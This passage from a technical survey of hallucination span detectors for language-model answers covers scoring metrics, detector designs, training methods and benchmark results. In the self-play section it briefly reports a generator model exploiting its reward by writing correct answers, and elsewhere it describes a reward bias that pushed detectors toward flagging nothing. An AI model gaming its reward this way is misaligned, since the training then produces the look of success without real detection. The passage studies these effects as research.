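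### Scoring against several annotators

When several people have labelled an answer, scoring requires a rule for which characters count as gold. Mu-SHROOM uses the majority vote, while *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) counts every character that at least one annotator marked. In the earlier example, three annotators marked the clinic answer's second sentence differently. On that sentence alone, a detector that marks "widely praised by patients" has an IoU of 0.54 under the majority rule and 0.90 under the SHROOM-Visions rule. SHROOM-Visions also counts any character the detector scores above zero as marked, so a detector that gives every character a tiny probability is scored as if it had marked the whole answer.

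Both competitions also compare the detector's scores with the soft labels, the share of annotators who marked each character. They use Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree. In the example, a detector that outputs 0.9 for "widely praised", 0.6 for "is" and "by patients", and 0 elsewhere ranks the characters as the soft labels do, so its correlation is 1, the maximum. A detector that outputs 0.02, 0.01 and 0 instead also has a correlation of 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it marks nothing and its IoU is 0.

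Real systems can show a similar split. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.422 but an IoU of only 0.032. A change to a system can also raise one metric and lower the other. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* treats five detectors as annotators and scores each span by the share of them that marked it. Across the 14 languages, this raised correlation by 5% on average but generally lowered IoU, also by about 5%. Correlation is the better guide for an interface that shades text by how doubtful it is, and IoU for one that simply highlights some words.

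For MaxIoU, the same team's comparison with the best-matching annotator, let Bᵢ be the set that annotator i marked. Then

MaxIoU = maxᵢ |D ∩ Bᵢ| / |D ∪ Bᵢ|

In the example, marking "widely praised by patients" scores 1 because it matches one annotator exactly. If the scorer counts two empty sets as a match, marking nothing also scores 1, because another annotator marked nothing. MaxIoU is useful for checking whether a low score comes only from disputed boundaries, but it is too lenient to be the main result.

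### Answer-level F1

Answer-level scoring flags the whole answer if the detector marks any span in it, so precision, recall and F1 count answers instead of characters. The detector that marked "opened in 2012" gets full credit for the clinic answer. A detector that marked only "120 beds", a correct detail, would also get full credit, although its span-F1 is 0.

Answer-level F1 also depends heavily on how many answers contain hallucinations. In RAGTruth's test set, Ogasa and Arase count hallucinations in 160 of 900 question-answering responses, 204 of 900 summaries and 579 of 900 data-to-text outputs. A detector that flags every answer would score an F1 of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.78 on these tasks, respectively.

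*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists answer-level results for LettuceDetect-large, a small model trained on RAGTruth to label each token as supported or not. Its F1 is 0.702 for question answering, 0.597 for summaries and 0.885 for data-to-text. The data-to-text score is only about 10 points above what flagging every answer would score on that task, while the question-answering score is 40 points above the same baseline for its task. The model's span-F1 on data-to-text is 0.600, so it often flags the right answer but marks the wrong words.

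### Ranking scores when hallucinated tokens are rare

Precision, recall, F1 and IoU all need a threshold that decides which tokens count as marked. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use curves that show performance at every threshold.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of correct tokens wrongly marked as hallucinated. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC, summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of tokens that are hallucinated.

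AUROC and PR-AUC can give very different impressions of the same detector. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activations to find the first token of each hallucinated span. These first tokens made up 265 of the 10,985 test tokens, or 2.4%. One classifier had a high AUROC of 0.895 but a PR-AUC of only 0.362.

Some invented but realistic numbers show why both can be true. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of the 265 tokens and wrongly marks 10% of the other 10,720. That is a good point on the ROC curve, but it means 212 correct marks and 1,072 false ones, so only about one mark in six is right. AUROC makes the false marks look few because it divides them by the large number of other tokens, while precision compares them with the correct marks, as a reader of the highlighted text would.

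The choice of metric can change which detector seems better. A simpler classifier in the same experiment had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.900, and a lower PR-AUC, 0.330. When Gupta and Buscaldi retrained this classifier on randomly chosen layers of the model, its AUROC fell to 0.854 while its PR-AUC rose to 0.380. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the rankings are uncertain, but AUROC and PR-AUC clearly don't move together.

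PR-AUC can also mislead, because the score from random guessing depends on how common the positive tokens are. The first classifier scored 0.362 on the first tokens of hallucinated spans, which is 15 times the level of guessing. It scored higher on later tokens, at 0.446, but that is only 1.7 times the level of guessing because later tokens made up 26.6% of the test text. Neither curve suits a detector that only lists spans, as many prompted language models do, because it produces no scores to rank. Huang and Lane chose F1 for SHAM-Bench partly for that reason.

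### Pooling or averaging

The method of averaging F1 across answers changes reported scores more than any other choice, but papers often give it a single line or don't mention it. A scorer can add up the marked, gold and overlapping text from all answers and then calculate one F1, or it can calculate F1 for each answer and take the mean.

Averaging needs a rule for clean answers, which have no gold spans. If the detector marks nothing in a clean answer, F1 is zero divided by zero. The usual rule sets it to 1, since marking nothing is correct. *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a Mu-SHROOM entry, states the same rule for IoU. If the detector marks even one word in a clean answer, the score is 0.

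Suppose we run three detectors on a test set with the clinic answer and three clean answers. The first marks only "opened in 2012". The second marks nothing. The third marks both hallucinated spans exactly, but it also marks one word in each clean answer.

| Detector | Pooled F1 | Mean F1 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marks "opened in 2012" only | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Marks nothing | 0 | 0.75 |
| Finds every hallucinated word, plus one false mark per clean answer | 0.77 | 0.25 |

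The detector that scores best under pooling scores worst under averaging, where the detector that flags nothing comes second with a respectable-looking score.

RAGTruth's test set has the same problem on a larger scale. Of the 900 question-answering responses, 740 are clean, so a detector that flags nothing averages 740/900, or 0.82. It averages 0.77 on summaries and 0.36 on data-to-text. Its pooled F1 is 0 on all three tasks. These baselines follow from Ogasa and Arase's counts, although neither paper in the table below reports them.

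| RAGTruth task | Flag nothing, averaged | LettuceDetect-large, averaged (Huang and Lane) | LettuceDetect-large, pooled (Dong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.82 | 0.833 | 0.644 |
| Summaries | 0.77 | 0.695 | 0.446 |
| Data-to-text | 0.36 | 0.614 | 0.600 |

On summaries, LettuceDetect-large has a lower averaged score than a detector that flags nothing, and on question answering the two are roughly level. It clearly beats that baseline only on data-to-text, where its own averaged score is lowest. These results don't make it a bad detector, because averaged scores mostly reflect how it behaves on clean answers. Its pooled scores show that it finds a good deal of hallucinated text.

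This reading assumes that SHAM-Bench gives an empty prediction a score of 1 when the answer has no hallucinations. Huang and Lane don't state their rule, but their results imply it. They report that one prompted model's average span-F1 on such answers rose from 0.13 to 0.67 when it reasoned before answering. These answers have no gold text for a prediction to overlap with, so every score would be 0 or undefined if empty predictions got no credit.

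SHAM-Bench has 875 question-answering responses, and *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives the same number for the official test split, but Ogasa and Arase count 900. The baseline for the smaller set is between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on how many of the 25 missing responses are clean, so LettuceDetect-large's 0.833 could be above or below it.

The two papers also seem to have scored slightly different outputs. The answer-level precision and recall in Dong and colleagues' table imply that LettuceDetect-large wrongly flagged 64 of the 696 clean summaries. The other 632 alone would give it an average of at least 0.70, slightly above the 0.695 in SHAM-Bench. That discrepancy is small compared with the 25-point gap between the averaged and pooled scores.

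Averaging also changes comparisons between real detectors. On RAGTruth's summaries, LettuceDetect-large beats a prompted GPT-5-mini by 0.695 to 0.541 in Huang and Lane's averaged scores, but the two are almost tied in Dong and colleagues' pooled scores, at 0.446 and 0.439. The papers used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference. But GPT-5-mini also marks a lot of text, with a pooled precision of 33% and recall of 66%, and averaging penalizes this heavily because one wrongly marked word lowers the score of a hallucination-free summary from 1 to 0.

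Some detectors flag nothing in practice. Ogasa and Arase tested Lookback Lens, a detector based on a model's attention weights, and found that it had learned to predict "no hallucination" almost everywhere. Its F1 on summaries was 0.0. Averaging with credit for flagging nothing could have given the same output a score of about 0.77. Su and colleagues found that using the same rule as a training reward can push a detector towards flagging nothing.

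An averaged score is easier to interpret when split into its parts. If c is the share of clean answers, s the share of those that the detector leaves unmarked, and f its mean F1 on the remaining answers, then

averaged score = c · s + (1 − c) · f

Changing c alone can shift the average score considerably. In the validation set that Ogasa and Arase took from RAGTruth's training data, 307 of 450 question-answering responses are clean, so a detector that flags nothing averages 0.68 there instead of 0.82.

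Pooling has weaknesses too. A few long spans can determine the score, and the score doesn't show how many clean answers contain a false mark, which matters to people who mostly read clean answers. Pooled F1 is still the safer headline figure, because a detector can't score well on it by marking nothing. Reporting s alongside it supplies most of the information that pooling hides.

When a paper doesn't say which method it used, its precision and recall can help identify it. Pooled F1 is always the harmonic mean of pooled precision and recall, and LettuceDetect-large's pooled scores fit this on all three tasks. In Huang and Lane's data-to-text results, LettuceDetect-large has a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.67, but an F1 of 0.614. A harmonic mean can't be lower than both of the numbers it averages, so this F1 must be an average over answers.

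An overall F1 can be computed by pooling the text from all tasks or by averaging the task scores. Dong and colleagues report an overall F1 of 58.9% for LettuceDetect-large, while the mean of its three task scores is 56.3%. They probably pooled the tasks, which gives more weight to those with more hallucinated text.

### What a reported score must state

- The unit: characters, words or tokens, and the tokenizer if tokens.
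- Which text counts as gold when annotators disagree.
- Whether the score pools all text or averages over answers, and how it combines tasks.
- The score for an empty prediction on a clean answer, the share of clean answers, and the result of flagging nothing.
- Precision and recall as well as F1, with the threshold that produced them.
- For AUROC or PR-AUC, the share of tokens that are hallucinated.

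## Detectors that compare the answer with evidence

These detectors read the request, the evidence and the finished answer. They need no access to the model that wrote the answer, so they can check text from any model, including one available only through an API. The best detectors on RAGTruth are small models trained only for this task, and they mark hallucinated words more accurately than GPT-5 does.

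### Encoder taggers

An encoder is a language model that reads text but doesn't write any. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. An encoder tagger adds a small layer that converts each answer token's vector into a probability that the token is unsupported. LettuceDetect has this design, and Kovács and colleagues describe how their 2026 version works:

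1. A program joins the request, the evidence and the answer into one sequence, so that the encoder can relate every answer token to every part of the evidence.
2. In training, each answer token has a label, supported or unsupported. The loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, covers only these tokens. The request and the evidence have no labels and affect the loss only through the answer tokens' vectors.
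3. In use, the program marks the answer tokens that the model classes as unsupported, joins neighbouring ones into spans, and converts the spans into character positions.

Suppose a tagger reads the clinic answer and gives "2012" a probability of 0.93, "widely" 0.81, "praised" 0.77, "by" 0.42 and "patients" 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, it marks three spans: "2012", "widely praised" and "patients". Because the tagger decides on each token separately, the low score for "by" splits "widely praised by patients" in two. The split lowers overlap scores only slightly, but it looks odd to a reader, and an editing program then has to fix two fragments instead of one phrase. Filling gaps of one or two tokens is an easy remedy.

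The original LettuceDetect-large builds on ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). For PsiloQA, Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT-base, a multilingual encoder with 0.3 billion. This encoder reached a mean IoU of 0.623 across the 14 languages, while a prompted Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.383. The comparison favours the encoder, which was trained on about 64,000 examples labelled in the same way as the test set, while the Qwen2.5 prompt included only a few. Even so, an encoder about a hundred times smaller can do this job well with suitable training data.

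### Predicting hidden words from the evidence

A tagger marks a word without showing which part of the evidence it conflicts with. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, from August 2026, uses the same ModernBERT-large encoder but tests whether a model could use the evidence to fill in the word if it were hidden.

The method replaces one answer token with a mask, a placeholder that hides it, and encodes the evidence together with the rest of the answer. It then compares the mask's vector with each evidence token's vector using cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. The highest similarity is the confidence score, and the method marks the hidden token as hallucinated if this score is below 0.68. The best-matching evidence token also shows the reader which part of the evidence to check.

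Training hides whole phrases. Two masks replace each phrase, one to match the start of an evidence passage and one to match its end, and the confidence c is the sum of the two similarities. The loss for a phrase is

- max(0, c − 0.8) if the phrase is hallucinated
- max(0, 1.4 − c) if it is faithful

This pushes hallucinated phrases below 0.8 and faithful ones above 1.4. The model learns which evidence word supports which answer word as a by-product, so nobody has to label the matches.

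On RAGTruth's question-answering task, the method finds 82.7% of the hallucinated text, compared with 62.1% for LettuceDetect-large. But its precision is lower (40.9% compared with 66.9%), and so is its F1 (54.8 compared with 64.4). Its F1 is also lower on summaries (40.3 compared with 44.6).

The detector's results depend on the type of error. It finds 75.8% of the text in RAGTruth's evident baseless additions but only 15.8% in evident conflicts. The paper attributes the gap to closely related wording in the evidence. In one example, the answer reports that a pharmacists' association "urged" certain laws when it had opposed them, and the hidden word matched "oppose" with a confidence of 0.787.

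The design also contributes to the problem because the score doesn't depend on the hidden word. Once the year in the clinic answer is hidden, the mask matches "2014" in the evidence equally well whether the answer gave 2012 or 2014. A further step could compare the matched word with the original one. An exact comparison would catch the wrong year but also flag harmless paraphrases such as "found" for "located", so the step would have to compare meanings.

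The pointers to the evidence are more promising. One of the researchers checked the best match for each of 588 faithful words. In 188 cases it was the exact evidence, and in another 267 it was in the right sentence or a relevant one, so 77% of the pointers were useful. An independent check would be more convincing.

### Writing out the spans

A generative detector is a language model that lists the hallucinated passages as text. Kovács and colleagues trained one from the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B. Their detector quotes each passage word for word and assigns it a category. For the clinic answer, it should return "2012" as a contradiction and "widely praised by patients" as an unsupported addition. A program then searches the answer for each quotation to find its position.

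That search often fails because models misquote. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* measured this with four models that marked errors in maths solutions and code. On average, only 64% of their quotations matched the original text exactly. The share was 96% for GPT-4.1 and 27% for a small DeepSeek model. The mismatches were mostly in formulas and paragraph breaks, so quotations from plain prose would probably match more often. Asking another model to repair the quotations, in up to three rounds, raised the share that matched to 98%, but each round requires more computation.

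A quotation can also match in more than one place. If a detector returns "12", the program will find it in both "2012" and "120 beds". Asking the model to include a neighbouring word or two would avoid this.

Kovács and colleagues compared their generative detector with an mmBERT tagger trained on the same data. The generative model had a higher span-F1 on every part of the test set and scored 0.689 overall, against the tagger's 0.642. But it also has almost seven times as many parameters and can read four times as much text, so the comparison doesn't show that writing out spans is better than tagging tokens. Broad training doesn't help on every benchmark, since the new 2B model scores 0.574 on RAGTruth, slightly below the 0.589 of the older and smaller LettuceDetect-large.

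The categories are less reliable than the spans. When a span counts only if its category is also right, the 2B model's overall score falls from 0.689 to 0.585.

### Prompting a general model

An LLM judge is a general language model that is instructed to detect hallucinations rather than specially trained to do so. Su and colleagues gave the model the evidence and the answer, asked whether the answer contained hallucinations, and had it reason in numbered steps before listing the hallucinated spans. This method can be set up in an afternoon, so it is a good one to try first.

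Judges tend to mark too much. On RAGTruth, GPT-5 finds 71% of the hallucinated text, more than any of the best trained detectors, but only 31% of what it marks is in the gold labels. Some of the excess must be correct text. Some may reflect a different standard for what to mark, because the prompt doesn't define hallucination and the judge has no examples of how RAGTruth's annotators chose their spans. Trained detectors have learned this one group's conventions, which partly explains their higher scores. A judge with a detailed guideline might close some of the gap.

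### Training a model to reason about spans

Su and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps a model find hallucinated spans. Qwen2.5-7B had a mean F1 of about 16 both with and without reasoning. But when they sampled many outputs per answer and kept the best, the model scored much higher with reasoning than without. It could sometimes find the right spans by reasoning, but not reliably. Picking the best output requires the gold labels, so this method can't be used as a detector, but the result suggested a way to train one.

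RL4HS uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for an output is its span-F1, or 1 if the answer has no hallucinations and the model returns an empty list.

RL4HS builds on an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training example, the model writes a group of outputs, 16 in this case, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one:

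advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

This setup favours empty lists. Suppose the model writes four outputs for a clean answer and four for the clinic answer, and two in each group are empty lists.

| Answer | Output | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after scaling |
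|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Empty list (two outputs) | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Clean | A false mark (two outputs) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Clinic | Empty list (two outputs) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Clinic | "120 beds" | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Clinic | "widely praised by patients" | 0.89 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

Over both groups, the empty lists have an average advantage of +0.21 and the other outputs average −0.21, although half the answers contain hallucinations. An empty list is always fully correct on a clean answer, while a list of spans for a hallucinated answer can be wrong in many ways and then often earns no more than an empty list. Su and colleagues found the same bias in Qwen2.5-7B's real outputs on all three RAGTruth tasks. As GRPO training went on, precision stayed high but recall gradually fell. The researchers had already given hallucinated and clean answers equal weight, so the mix of examples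 wasn't the cause.

Lowering the reward for a correct empty list does not fix this, because the advantages stay the same. If the reward drops from 1 to 0.5, the clean group's rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. Any other factor also cancels, because every other output for a clean answer earns 0.

RL4HS instead multiplies the advantages by 0.5 after normalisation, but only for clean answers. Su and colleagues call this class-aware policy optimization (CAPO). It lowers the average advantage of an empty list from +0.21 to −0.04 (last column of the table), so the incentive to return one disappears.

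With the 7B model, CAPO raised mean recall over the three tasks from 47.3% to 51.2% and lowered precision from 64.9% to 62.9%. Mean F1 rose from 54.2 to 55.9. The clearest gain was in data-to-text, where F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4 and repeated runs varied by only about half a point. F1 didn't improve on summaries, and the small gain in question answering was well within the variation between runs. Su and colleagues also tried removing the division by the standard deviation, so that a smaller reward would have an effect, and the best version scored 54.7.

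It's less clear how much the reasoning contributes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without reasoning, gave the 7B model a mean F1 of 50.1. Su and colleagues credit the reasoning for the improvement, but RL4HS also trains directly on the score used in the test, and fine-tuning doesn't. Testing reinforcement learning without written reasoning would separate the two effects.

Users also can't depend on the reasoning as an explanation. In one example, the model correctly flags a claim that a restaurant offers catering, but its reasons include "typo or misinterpretation". Su and colleagues describe such reasoning as faithful, but that is hard to establish from a few examples.

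### A teacher that asks questions

When every output in a group scores 0, all the advantages are 0, so the model learns nothing from that example. This happens most often with the hardest examples. Dong and colleagues designed SOPO to address this problem by adding a teacher, a second language model that gives hints during training.

The student model first writes its reasoning and a list of spans. If the span-F1 is below 0.6, the teacher gives a hint, except when the program randomly withholds it to keep the student from depending on hints. The teacher sees the evidence, the correct spans and the student's reasoning. It identifies the first wrong step and asks a question about it, but is instructed not to give the answer. If the student accepted "2012" in its second step, the teacher might point to that step and ask what the evidence says about the clinic's opening. The student then tries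 again, with a limit of six attempts.

To keep the student from failing on purpose to get hints, the reward is the average score over all attempts, reduced by a further 20% for each extra attempt. A student that scores 0.25 at first and 1 after a hint averages 0.625 and receives 0.5. A student that finds everything on the first attempt receives 1. After training, the student works alone and gets one attempt.

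Dong and colleagues apply this reduction before normalisation. They call CAPO's scaling after normalisation mathematically unsound because the advantages in a group should average zero. The objection holds if the factor varies within a group, as theirs does. But CAPO's factor depends only on whether the answer is clean, so it is the same for the whole group and the average stays zero.

SOPO's 4B student reached a span-F1 of 63.3 on RAGTruth. From the same starting point, ordinary GRPO reached 60.2 and CAPO 60.4. Dong and colleagues also varied the type of feedback:

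| Feedback | Span-F1 |
|---|---|
| Analysis and a guiding question | 63.3 |
| Question only | 62.3 |
| Analysis and a question, with facts revealed | 61.7 |
| Short direct instruction | 60.8 |
| Analysis only | 59.5 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the question. Revealing facts raised rewards early in training but produced a worse detector, probably because the student learned to use the hints instead of checking the evidence.

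The teacher is useful in SOPO because it has the correct spans and responds to the student's own mistakes, not because it is a better detector. The main teacher, an 80B Qwen model, scores only 39.9 when it detects spans by itself, while a student fine-tuned on reasoning that this teacher had written in advance scored 50.1.

The advantage over GRPO and CAPO held up when Dong and colleagues ran each finished model on the test set ten times. But they trained each model only once, so some of the difference may be luck in training. The gain over GRPO was 3.1 points for the 4B student, 1.9 for a 1.7B student and only 0.4 for an older 8B student.

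### Training without span labels

RL4HS and SOPO both need gold spans. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the detector only for a correct verdict on the whole answer, so the detector can train on unlimited generated examples. Two copies of one model, a generator and a detector, train against each other. The generator writes hallucinated answers and gets a higher reward the less often the detector catches them, but no reward if the detector never catches them. The detector then trains on these answers mixed with faithful ones.

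The generator soon learned to exploit the reward by writing correct answers, which the detector rightly left unmarked. Yang and colleagues therefore reward an output only if it lacks the expected answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the evidence. In a check of ten outputs, nine were real hallucinations with these rules, compared with none without them.

One round of this training raised a 7B detector's average answer-level F1 on RAGTruth from 78.9 to 80.5. The detector outputs spans, but Yang and colleagues report no span-level scores. The reward does little to encourage accurate span placement, because marking any word in a hallucinated answer earns full credit. The method improves verdicts on whole answers with few resources, but whether it helps locate errors is unknown.

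### Results on RAGTruth

The table gives pooled scores, in percent, compiled by Dong and colleagues. Su and colleagues published only averages over the three tasks, so the pooled RL4HS figures were reconstructed from its scores on the individual tasks.

| Detector | Type | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| o3 | Prompted judge | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
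| RL4HS-14B | Reasoning detector | 60.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| LettuceDetect-large (0.4B) | Encoder tagger | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| SOPO-4B | Reasoning detector | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |

LettuceDetect-large and RL4HS-14B have nearly the same pooled score, although RL4HS has 35 times as many parameters. When the three tasks are averaged instead, RL4HS leads by 58.3 to 56.3. RL4HS is much better on summaries (57.6 to 44.6), but LettuceDetect-large is much better on question answering (64.4 to 54.8). SOPO is close to the better of the two on both of these tasks and ahead of them on data-to-text. For a team that checks only one kind of answer, the score for that task is more useful than the overall score.

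The best detector misses about 40% of the hallucinated text, and a third of what it marks isn't in the gold labels. Some of these misses reflect disagreement about which spans to mark, since RAGTruth's annotators often disagreed about this too.

GPT-5 and o3 date from 2025, and the comparison has not been tested with the proprietary models of late 2026. The gap may be smaller for those models. In results listed by Yang and colleagues, the somewhat newer GPT-5.2 scores 86.1 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 answer-level tests, while the best specialised detector in their table scores 86.4. But a model that judges whole answers well may still mark the wrong spans, so anyone choosing a detector now should try a current model on their own labelled examples before training anything.

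### Code and tool output

Evidence for a coding assistant consists of source files, test results and the output of other programs. In July 2026, Kovács and colleagues tested detectors on such material and on several kinds of document. These are the span-F1 scores of their two trained models and of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that they prompted as a judge:

| Evidence | Generative detector (2B) | mmBERT tagger (0.3B) | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
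|---|---|---|---|
| Software READMEs | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Research papers | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Judges do reasonably well on documents but poorly on tool output and code. On code, even the best judge, the 550B model Nemotron-3-Ultra with a task-specific prompt, scored only 0.22, and the older LettuceDetect-large, trained on ordinary text, scored 0.17.

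Judges fail on code mainly because they flag correct new lines. A bug fix contains code that the repository doesn't yet have, so a judge that searches the evidence for each line of the answer won't find the new ones. It should instead check whether the change does what the request asked and whether the functions it calls exist. Explaining this in the prompt only raised Nemotron's precision from 0.11 to 0.13. In a smaller check, judges also treated a function as invented when its definition had been cut from the evidence.

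Four detectors that classify whole answers had similar problems. MiniCheck-7B flagged nearly every code answer, so it caught all the hallucinated ones but had a precision of only 0.50 on a test set where half the answers contain errors.

The comparison favours the two trained models. Their training examples contain errors planted by the same procedure as those in the test set, though in different repositories, while the judges and the older LettuceDetect were not trained on such errors. The 2B model's score of 0.60 may therefore overstate how well it would detect mistakes that coding assistants make on their own. The judges' low precision is a more general problem, because almost every useful answer from a coding assistant contains correct new code.

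### Checking mathematics without documents

Checking a maths solution usually requires no outside evidence, because the problem contains everything needed. TokenHD, the detector from *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (May 2026), reads only the question and the solution and scores each token. Like an encoder tagger, it generates no reasoning. It builds on ordinary Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

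Since wrong tokens are rare, a detector can get a low loss by giving every token a low score. TokenHD counters this by weighting wrong and correct tokens by each other's share. If 4% of the tokens in a solution are wrong, they each get a weight of 0.96 and the rest get 0.04, so both groups have the same total weight in the loss.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* tests the detectors on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to problems from the Math-500 benchmark. The first column of scores is the average token-level F1 on flawed solutions, and the second is the share of tokens left unmarked in correct ones.

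| Model | F1 on flawed solutions | Unmarked in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompted | 9.9 | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 46.6 | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 55.1 | 99.8% |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8% |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 98.7% |
| o4-mini, prompted | 71.4 | 99.9% |

The smallest TokenHD model finds errors almost as well as the largest. The extra size mainly reduces false marks, from about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions to about 1%. This reduction matters if most solutions are correct. The larger model also finds more errors on harder competition problems.

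The gold labels come from GPT-5 and o3, so these scores measure agreement with two strong models. Human raters, helped by another model, gave a sample of the labels 4.6 out of 5. The paper also reports that TokenHD-8B beats a 72B process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, by at least 30 points. That comparison is less informative because every token in a step gets the same score, which penalises the larger model on a task it wasn't designed for.

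TokenHD can't replace a detector that checks the answer against evidence. It can find a faulty calculation, but the question doesn't include the information needed to check when the clinic opened.

### Cost and speed

None of these papers times all the designs on the same hardware, but a rough calculation can compare them. Dong and colleagues estimate that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. The calculation here assumes 850 tokens for the request and evidence together, 150 for the answer, and 50 for a list of spans. SOPO's reasoning and list average 751 tokens.

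| Design | Tokens processed | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder tagger, 0.4B | 1,000 read | 0.8 |
| Generative detector, 2B | 1,000 read, 50 written | 4 |
| SOPO, 4B | 1,000 read, 751 written | 14 |
| Masked prediction, 0.4B | 1,000 read, 150 times | 120 |

Masked prediction takes the most computation, even with its small encoder, because the encoder has to process the whole input again for each answer token. But these passes don't depend on one another, so a GPU can run many at once. A reasoning detector has to generate its tokens in order, which makes the user wait.

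Shorter reasoning makes the detector faster. In tests by Dong and colleagues with 32 requests running at once, the GRPO version of the 4B detector writes 1,250 tokens on average and takes 478 milliseconds per answer, while the SOPO version writes 751 tokens and takes 254 milliseconds. A 4B model is unlikely to write 751 tokens in a quarter of a second, so these figures are probably total time divided by the number of answers, and a single user would wait longer. SOPO also needs about 11% more GPU time in training than GRPO.

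Long evidence can rule out some detector designs. The mmBERT tagger from Kovács and colleagues handles 8,192 tokens at a time, while their generative detector handles 32,768. This difference matters most for code, where the evidence may include several files.

An encoder tagger is the natural starting point for a service that has to check every answer. A reasoning detector could then recheck only the answers that the tagger flags, which would remove some false marks with a moderate amount of extra computation. But it would not recheck the answers that the tagger passes as clean. LettuceDetect-large flags 78% of RAGTruth's hallucinated answers, so the other 22% would reach the reader unless the team lowered the tagger's threshold and rechecked more answers.

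## Detectors that read the generating model's own signals

For every token it writes, a language model computes hidden states (a vector of numbers at each layer), attention weights that set how much each earlier token contributes, and a probability for every possible next token. The detectors in this section use these signals from a single run to detect hallucinations. Most need no outside evidence, so they can check an answer the model wrote from memory. Some can flag an invented name while the model is still writing.

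### Token probabilities

The signal that takes the least compute to obtain is the probability the model gave each token it chose. If the clinic's opening year is uncertain, the probability spreads over several years, so whichever year the model writes has a low probability. Entropy measures this spread. It is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all possible next tokens v, and it is zero when one token has all the probability.

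It is harder to combine these numbers into a verdict on an answer. Perplexity, exp(−(1/T) Σ log pᵢ) for an answer of T tokens, averages over the whole text, so a few unlikely tokens barely affect it in a long answer. Using only the least likely token has the opposite fault, because a rare but correct surname can also be improbable. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, propose a compromise. They slide a window of three tokens along the answer, average the probabilities inside it, and keep the lowest average:

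LSC = minⱼ (pⱼ + pⱼ₊₁ + pⱼ₊₂) / 3

A low score suggests hallucination. Suppose a model wrote the first sentence of the clinic answer with these probabilities:

| The | clinic | opened | in | 2012 | and | has | 120 | beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The lowest window is "2012 and has", with an average probability of 0.57, and perplexity is 1.37. If the model adds another 50 tokens with probability 0.95 each, perplexity drops to 1.10, close to its minimum of 1, while the lowest window stays at 0.57.

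A drawback of the window is that a single unlikely token can't pull the average below about 0.67 if the tokens around it have probabilities near 1. The method therefore works best when several tokens in a row have low probabilities.

Qiao and colleagues tested the score on short answers to four sets of questions. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.825 for perplexity and 0.733 for EigenScore, which compares five sampled answers. The results were less consistent elsewhere. On SQuAD, the score reached 0.699 with Llama-2-7B but only 0.538 with Qwen2.5-7B, which is little better than guessing. Averaging over three tokens instead of using the single lowest one added about four points on SQuAD with Llama-2-7B, but only one on TriviaQA.

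These tests evaluate whole answers. The lowest window identifies a place in the text, but Qiao and colleagues didn't check whether the hallucination is there. Some of what they label hallucination isn't invented content. In one example, the model repeats part of the question and stops before naming the mountains it was asked about.

### The first token of a hallucinated span

Even a good probability score would struggle to mark a whole hallucinated span, because the tokens after the first are much harder to detect. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* recomputed the token probabilities of RAGTruth answers from four open models and grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position in the span. Entropy separated hallucinated first tokens from correct text with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens, every signal had an AUROC barely above 0.5.

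The median span in this data has six to eight tokens, so most hallucinated text looks normal by this measure. A detector based on probabilities may find where an error starts, but it needs another way to find where it ends. Even the first-token signal is unreliable for individual answers, because its strength varied greatly between them.

### Attention patterns

Attention weights describe connections between tokens, so they might carry information about a whole phrase. Ogasa and Arase start from the idea that attention becomes lopsided when a model hallucinates. For each answer token, they measure:

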